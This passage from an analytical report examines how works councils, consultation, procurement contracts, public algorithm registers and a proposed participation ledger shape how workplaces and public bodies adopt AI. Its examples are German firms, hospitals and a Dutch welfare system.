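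The representatives also had different powers, since most of the European workplaces were in countries where employees have weaker rights over technology than in Germany. Belloc's results are therefore mainly evidence about consultation and bargaining, and weaker evidence about what happens when employees can delay a launch.

German councils have more power over some technologies than others. A robot that welds behind a fence may record little about anyone, so the councils' right over monitoring probably matters less for robots than for workplace software. Councils could therefore have little effect on whether a plant buys robots but still slow its adoption of software. If so, Genz's small negative result may be a better guide to AI than the more encouraging result on robots.

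The studies provide little evidence that representation stops companies from adopting new technology. They don't show how much it delays adoption, because none measured the time between a manager's proposal and the launch.

### An experiment with simulated management software

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD study at three German manufacturers, tested what employees and managers would agree to if they redesigned a tool together, which surveys also can't show. Participants worked with a simulation of software that performs some of a manager's tasks. The researchers could change its design in ways that affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs.

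Workers, managers and members of works councils discussed the options and agreed on a design that they judged would improve jobs and preserve the productivity gains. This suggests that the two aims do not always conflict. For instance, software that gives warehouse workers their next five tasks instead of one might let them plan their own route without slowing them down.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment in their case for stronger workers' rights, but it provides only limited evidence. Participants believed the design would preserve productivity, but a simulation can't show whether it would after six months of late deliveries and staff shortages. The firms all had councils and were willing to take part, so they may have been more cooperative than most. Milanez calls for tests with more participants, in other industries and countries.

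### From robots to AI

A robot usually stays in a factory for years, whereas an AI tool may change every month. If a council delays deployment by three months, the plant loses 2.5 per cent of the useful life of a robot that lasts ten years, but 25 per cent of the life of an AI model that the vendor replaces after a year. The manager's objection about speed is therefore stronger for AI than the research on robots suggests.

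Companies have also taken up generative AI, which produces text and images, very quickly. The share of German workplaces using it rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to Friedrich and Kagerl's *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*.

Employers and works councils can save time by agreeing on uses of AI rather than products. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, advises companies to negotiate over categories of AI use because "tools get replaced". The council would then approve some tools before anyone had seen them, so it would need a way to reopen talks if a new tool worked very differently.

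The benefits of councils may not fully carry over to AI either. Plants with councils trained many more workers when the robots arrived, but training then fell most of the way back to its usual level. With AI, staff may need new training after every major update. On the other hand, a company thinks hard before it spends a large sum on a robot, but may subscribe to a mediocre AI tool because it is cheap. Pressure from councils to reject poor tools could therefore be more valuable for AI than for robots.

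There is some direct evidence that employees with more influence are readier to use AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12 per cent of whom used generative AI at work. Among employees in occupations where it could save a lot of time, those with more say in decisions at their workplace were more likely to use it. The questions about influence covered matters such as whether managers consulted employees before setting objectives, but not whether there was a works council. Managers may give more say to confident employees who would try a chatbot anyway.

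Many employees use AI tools without waiting for permission. Kalff and Simbeck (2026) surveyed 410 human-resources managers in Germany for *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, and 183 of them reported informal use of AI tools, regardless of their employer's policy. The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT showed that a council has little power over tools that people use through their own accounts. If official approval takes too long, more employees may turn to such tools.

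Some companies avoid their councils in other ways. A consultant who advises councils told Kalff and Simbeck that international companies increasingly move personnel work to offices abroad when they don't want to negotiate over sensitive AI analysis. Kalff and Simbeck also report that companies may play down the AI in a product to avoid the council's attention. These accounts come from a few interviews, so they don't show how common the tactics are. But the tactics would distort a survey of AI adoption, because a company that had only moved or renamed its AI could appear to have adopted less of it.

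The same rights can also improve a product before anyone negotiates over it. One vendor told Kalff and Simbeck that its shift-planning software uses no personal data to predict how many patients or shoppers will arrive. The vendor chose this design partly to avoid the stricter requirements for data protection and co-determination. Its customers can introduce the software faster, and the software doesn't monitor their employees.

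### What Oxford's study could settle

Researchers at Oxford are studying works councils and AI directly. Their project runs from November 2025 to September 2028 and combines official records on German companies with new surveys of employers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*. The researchers want to know whether companies adopt AI, what kind they adopt and how they use it. Schmidt Sciences (2026), a non-profit that funds research, announced a grant to Johanna Barop, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, to investigate whether workers' participation leads companies towards AI that complements people instead of replacing them.

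If the surveys include enough companies without councils, the project could compare them with companies that have councils. The Weizenbaum survey could not do this because every company in it had one. The project could show, for example, whether companies with councils buy more tools that help call-centre staff find answers and fewer that replace the staff.

Showing that the councils caused any difference will be harder. Researchers could use a German rule similar to the Italian one. When a workplace reaches 200 employees, one member of its council can stop ordinary work and spend the time on council business. If workplaces with 210 employees handled AI differently from those with 190, the extra time would be a likely reason. But this comparison would measure the effect of giving a council more time, not the effect of having a council.

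The researchers would also need dates to find out whether councils slow AI adoption. They could ask each employer when managers first proposed a system, when staff began to use it, and whether they were still using it a year later. A council that delayed a launch by three months may still have saved time overall if it kept the company from buying a tool it would soon have abandoned.

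## Who is represented, and can they reach the model itself?

A works council can delay or improve an AI tool only in workplaces where employees have elected a council. In 2015, 41 per cent of German workers had a council at their workplace, according to figures that Findeisen and colleagues cite. The share was 9 per cent in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89 per cent in those with more than 500.

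*Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut, 2025) reports that the share of private-sector employees with a works council fell from 49 per cent in 1996 to 37 per cent in 2024, in workplaces with at least five staff. If public-sector staff councils are counted too, half of health and social care workers had a council in 2024, but only 16 per cent of retail workers and 8 per cent of hotel and restaurant workers did.

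Employees have to start a council themselves. In a café with eight staff, someone would have to propose one while working beside the owner every day. The café may need a council less than a factory does, because a waiter can complain about a new shift-planning app directly to the person who bought it. But the owner has no duty to negotiate, and the app may record the waiter's speed as closely as it would in a large chain.

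The hospital with the ranking tool might also have no works council, even if it were a large hospital in Germany, if a religious organisation ran it. The Works Constitution Act does not cover religious organisations' charitable institutions. The two main church welfare organisations, Diakonie and Caritas, employ more than 1.3 million people. Church employers often have other forms of staff representation, but Hohendanner and Kohaut note that these lack the same co-determination rights.

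This makes the Weizenbaum survey's results less encouraging. The survey found a roughly even split between involved and sidelined councils. If that split held for all private-sector employees with a council, fewer than one in five private-sector employees would have a council that managers regularly involve.

Even a strong council represents only some of the people a decision affects. Findeisen and colleagues cite research showing that manual workers elected to councils put great weight on keeping existing staff. Plants with councils also hired fewer people when robots arrived, and those who might otherwise have been hired had no one to speak for them.

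### Whom employers consult

Employees without a council or a union depend mostly on voluntary consultation. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management. Almost two-thirds of firms that use it consult workers or their representatives, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

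TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reads the survey less favourably. It says in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that firms claiming to consult workers mainly consult managers. TUAC has an interest in showing that voluntary consultation falls short. The OECD's brief does not break down whom firms consulted, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. But the claim is plausible, because a firm that had asked only its team leaders could truthfully answer that it had consulted staff.

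Consulting managers is sensible up to a point, since these tools take over part of their work and many managers see the risks. Of the managers who used the tools, 27 per cent thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. But a supervisor who sees that a warehouse team is tired may not know that the software's targets leave its members no time to go to the toilet.

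Staff can influence adoption even when they aren't consulted. In OECD figures for firms that had not adopted such tools, staff resistance was the second most common reason managers gave, after cost, in every country except the United States. The figures don't show whether this resistance stopped harmful tools or useful ones.

### When groups want different things

Better representation reveals more disagreements. Suppose the hospital considers software that listens to conversations with patients and drafts the notes. Nurses may want it badly, because it would save each of them an hour of typing a day. A patient who needs to talk about drug use or a violent husband may not want a machine listening. In a bank, customers may like a chatbot that answers at three in the morning, while call-centre staff expect to lose their jobs to it.

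Staff and the public can also have different interests in how people use a tool. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the study of a Dutch city's algorithm register, describes Avola, which advises caseworkers on who is eligible for welfare benefits. The study raises the possibility that caseworkers feel pressure to accept its advice, because they have little time and must justify any departure from it to quality-assurance staff. A caseworker would then find it easier to accept a wrong recommendation, but the applicant needs her to challenge it.

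Some of these conflicts have a simple solution. The hospital can let each patient refuse the note-taking software, and nurses can use it with everyone else. The bank can use its chatbot only at night, or promise that nobody will lose a job because of it. Individual refusal doesn't work for the ranking tool, because moving one patient up the list moves another down. The groups it affects need a way to decide together.

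### Separate bodies, weighted seats and published dissent

One option is to give patients and nurses separate bodies. Patients may speak more freely if the nurses who care for them are not in the room, and nurses can discuss mistakes without alarming patients. Each body could have the main say on different matters. Nurses might decide with managers whether anyone may use the rankings to time them, while a patients' panel, perhaps chosen by lot, might consider what to tell patients and how they can complain.

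The weakness of separate bodies for patients and nurses is that management usually has to choose between them, and it can cite either one to justify overruling the other. A rule that each body must see the other's advice before management decides would make this harder.

Another option is a joint committee with a fixed number of seats for each group, though that number can be a poor guide to a group's power. Suppose a committee of nine decides by simple majority and the members of each group vote together.

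| Managers | Nurses | Patients | Who can win a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Any two groups |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Any two groups |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Managers alone |

A second seat gives patients no more voting power, because with one seat they could already form a majority with either of the other groups. But if one more seat moves from nurses to managers, managers can win every vote. Before accepting seats on a committee, a group should work out which groups, alone or together, can outvote it.

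The committee could instead require a majority within each group for a few especially sensitive decisions, such as using recordings of patients to assess nurses. This protects small groups but also gives each a veto. If the committee used the rule for every decision, two patients could block an alert that every nurse wanted.

The easiest option to adopt is a duty to publish dissent, which would work for a joint committee much as it does for an advisory board. If the committee approves the note-taking software by seven votes to two, the two patients who voted against it can publish their reasons alongside the decision, although this does little if nobody outside the hospital reads them.

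There is little direct evidence about which arrangement works best for AI. For most hospital tools, separate bodies and published dissent seem a better starting point than a large committee with negotiated seats. Each group can state its own view, and the hospital doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh nurses' votes against patients'.

### What the atlas of participation can show

Representation is of limited use if the people represented cannot influence the most important choices. Mushkani's atlas of 131 participatory AI projects records the stages at which people took part. Many projects involved them at more than one stage.

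| Stage | Projects | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

In these projects, people were much more likely to help define the problem or oversee the system than to help build the model. But Mushkani describes the atlas as "a map of documented legibility", because it shows only projects with public records that researchers could find and understand.

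A project is easier to find if a law requires it to publish information, a funder demands reports or someone is paid to write about it. The searches were mainly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. A farming co-operative that helped train a crop-disease model and discussed it only at local meetings would probably be missing.

The records also vary in quality. Mushkani gave 25 of them the lowest of three grades for evidence and marked 24 as needing further review, often because it was unclear whether they belonged in the atlas. Only 29 records have an end date, so the atlas gives little evidence of how long participation lasts.

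These gaps could make the figures for model-building too low, because engineers may not record a conversation that changed how they trained a model, or too high, because universities often publish technical work in detail. Still, there is good reason to expect few people to take part in training, at least for general-purpose models.

### Why nurses can't retrain the model

Training the largest general-purpose models can cost more than a billion dollars. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) write in *Participatory AI* that this cost creates barriers "no community-based process can realistically overcome". The group, mostly based at Aarhus University in Denmark, wants to revive the tradition of the Scandinavian union projects.

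Elmqvist and colleagues present five case studies, covering schools, creative work, online knowledge, agriculture and manufacturing. All concern systems adapted for a particular use, such as those built on top of a general-purpose model. Elmqvist and colleagues think participation has the most influence there, because local knowledge can shape the data used to adapt the system and the way people work with it. They raise questions about who should govern the underlying models but do not claim to answer them. Even strong supporters of workplace democracy therefore leave participants with little say in how those models are trained.

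Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool uses a general-purpose model to read nurses' notes. The nurses' influence depends on which part of the system they want to change.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What the nurses could change |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The company that trained it | Almost nothing |
| Ranking tool | The vendor | Features that enough customers want |
| Local settings | The hospital, within limits set by the vendor | When alerts sound and which notes the tool reads |
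| Use on the ward | The hospital | Whether nurses may ignore the ranking, or whether to use it at all |

If the model misreads an abbreviation, the nurses can't correct what it learned in training. The vendor may not be able to either, since it often pays another company for access to a model, sending it text and receiving only the answers. The model's developer could make a change, but it has many other customers to consider.

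The vendor can still fix the problem without changing the model. It could replace the abbreviation with the full word before sending the note to the model, or add an instruction explaining what the abbreviation means at this hospital. Fixes like these are enough for many complaints, but they are less useful if nurses think the model generally underestimates pain in patients who speak little English, because no single instruction is likely to correct that reliably. A fix may also stop working when the developer replaces the model.

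*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024), an influential account of this problem summarised by Elmqvist and colleagues, describes a "participatory ceiling" that limits how much control communities can have over general-purpose models. It proposes adding a field-specific layer between the general model and its individual uses. A group of hospitals could, for example, maintain shared test cases, rules and adapted models for nursing. Each hospital would have less say over these shared resources than over its own settings, but together the hospitals would have much more influence over vendors than eight nurses in a workshop.

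A hospital could also download a model's weights, keep the same version for years and train it further on its own notes. This gives the nurses more to influence, although the developer has already made the original choices about training. The hospital also becomes responsible for security and maintenance, which a small hospital may reasonably decide it can't afford.

### Putting conditions in the purchase contract

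A hospital that can't change a model can still set conditions for buying a tool built on it. Besides error rates and fair exit terms, it might demand notice of every change to the model, time to test each update before it reaches the wards, and the right to keep the old version for a while if an update fails.

The vendor needs matching terms with the developer of the general-purpose model, because it can't promise a month's notice of a change if the developer gives it only a week. A small vendor may be unable to get such terms, but then the hospital at least learns before signing that the product could change without warning.

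Nurses have a further problem because the contract is between the hospital and the vendor. If an update makes the tool worse, only the hospital can demand a repair, and managers may prefer to avoid a dispute. A works agreement or union contract could require the hospital to enforce its rights against the vendor when the tool fails the nurses' own tests.

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, suggests conditions for public bodies to include when they buy AI. The vendor would supply a record with each release, connecting people's contributions to changes in the system. The buyer could repeat the vendor's tests, and the vendor would add a new test after a reported harm. Mushkani presents these clauses as templates for discussion, and none of the projects he studied had adopted them.

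Governments already put other conditions in AI contracts, such as the independent audits planned for Oakland's cameras. Large buyers may also influence products by refusing to buy unsuitable ones. An individual hospital has less power, and a vendor with many other customers may reject its conditions. The vendor would find it harder to refuse a group of hospitals that buy together.

### What public registers leave out

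Contract terms protect people only if someone checks that they are followed, and outsiders can't check a system they don't know about. Cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki therefore publish registers of the algorithms they use. The register in the Avola study covered 18 systems in use and two the city had withdrawn. For each system, residents could find information such as its purpose, the data it used and how to complain.

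Avola should be relatively easy to explain because it is a "rule engine", software that applies written rules (here, the law on welfare benefits), rather than a general-purpose model. The researchers held separate workshops for city staff and for outside experts from civil-society organisations and the ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints against the city. They wanted to find out how much of the system each group could reconstruct from the register.

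The outside experts found important gaps in the register. The city stated there that it had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it had found or who had taken part. The experts also couldn't tell whether the assessments applied to the current version of Avola. One member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. Staff had written, in answer to a question about how the city measured Avola's errors, that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers found no evidence that Avola violated fundamental rights, but the city has little basis for calling errors marginal if it doesn't count them. If it also handles complaints one at a time, it may correct individual decisions without noticing that the same faulty rule caused all of them.

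Registers can still be useful. The study cites earlier research which found that they had a "disciplinary effect", because officials had to list their systems and check whether someone had assessed the risks. Journalists and campaigners can use an entry to start a formal request for documents, although a person who has just lost her benefits is unlikely to do so. More technical detail might help experts but make the register even harder for her to use, so a city could publish a short explanation for residents and a fuller technical record for people who help them.

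A study of one system can't show how well registers work in general. But if outsiders struggle to check software that follows written rules, they would learn even less from a similar register entry for a general-purpose model, whose behaviour nobody can work out from a list of rules.

### The participation ledger

A register lists systems, and Mushkani's proposed six-step "participation ledger" would also record what people asked for, what changed as a result and whether the change lasted.

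1. **Contribution.** Someone reports a problem. The ledger records the report, along with what the person has agreed to, how they will be paid and how others may reuse their work.
2. **Change.** Engineers record what they altered and link it to the report.
3. **Test.** They write a test for the problem that anyone with access can repeat.
4. **Check.** They run the test on every new version and record the result.
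5. **Voucher.** If a version fails, an authorised representative of the community can ask the organisation to pause or restrict that function.
6. **Credit.** If the test catches a fault, the people who contributed to it earn credit, which a contract could turn into payment.

In an example from Mushkani, residents use an image generator to discuss plans for a waterfront and notice that its pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. Engineers correct this and add a test, which the next version of the model fails. The residents' representative pauses the image generator until the engineers repair it, and the residents who contributed to the test receive credit.

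The same process could protect the nurses' correction to the ranking tool. They would supply notes containing the abbreviation, and the hospital would test every update on them before launch. The nurses would not need access to the model, because the test checks only its output. If the vendor used their notes to test the tool at forty hospitals, credits could also address the complaint that the nurses had improved a commercial product for nothing.

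Existing projects rarely keep such records. Mushkani examined public documents from four participatory projects in urban planning, including several he had worked on. Only one clearly stated how it paid participants, and none fully linked people's contributions to specific changes. Some projects may have kept better private records, but outsiders could not use them to check what had changed.

A ledger would not by itself give participants power. A voucher works only if the organisation has agreed to honour it, and only within that organisation. The nurses' representative could pause the ranking tool at their hospital, but could not make the developer retrain its model. The ledger makes it easy to detect later changes or deletions, but it can't ensure that an engineer records an inconvenient request in the first place.

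A hospital could also use the ledger to identify nurses who complain often, so Mushkani would allow people to contribute under pseudonyms or through a representative. People might submit trivial tests to earn credits, and filling in records could leave staff less time to fix the problems. For a small hospital, a shared spreadsheet with dates, requests and replies might provide much of the benefit at far lower cost.

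### How to test the remedies

Governments have tried registers and some contract conditions, but the ledger is still a proposal. Mushkani has tested only whether sample records fit its format. He suggests measuring how many contributions have complete links to later changes, whether an independent reviewer can follow those links within a set time, and whether vouchers affect releases. These tests are sensible, but an organisation could pass the first two by keeping excellent records of minor changes.

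A harder test would reintroduce a known fault. With the vendor's help, several hospitals could run a trial update that again misreads the nurses' abbreviation, using old notes so that no patient was at risk. Some hospitals would have contract conditions, some would also have a ledger, and others would follow their normal procedure. Researchers would record who noticed the fault, how long it took and whether the hospital blocked the update. If the ledger performed no better than a spreadsheet, hospitals could avoid the expense of a ledger.

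Registers need a different test because they are meant to help outsiders, and counting website visits would not show whether they do. Researchers could give advisers a set of real benefit decisions, some of them wrong, and let half of the advisers use the register. If the register works, that half should find more of the errors and know where to challenge them.

Cases where participants and managers disagree will be the most revealing, because almost any hospital will pause a tool that is plainly broken. To find out whether a voucher gives nurses real power, researchers would have to look for cases where managers wanted to launch an update, it failed the nurses' test, and the old version stayed in use until the vendor fixed the problem.
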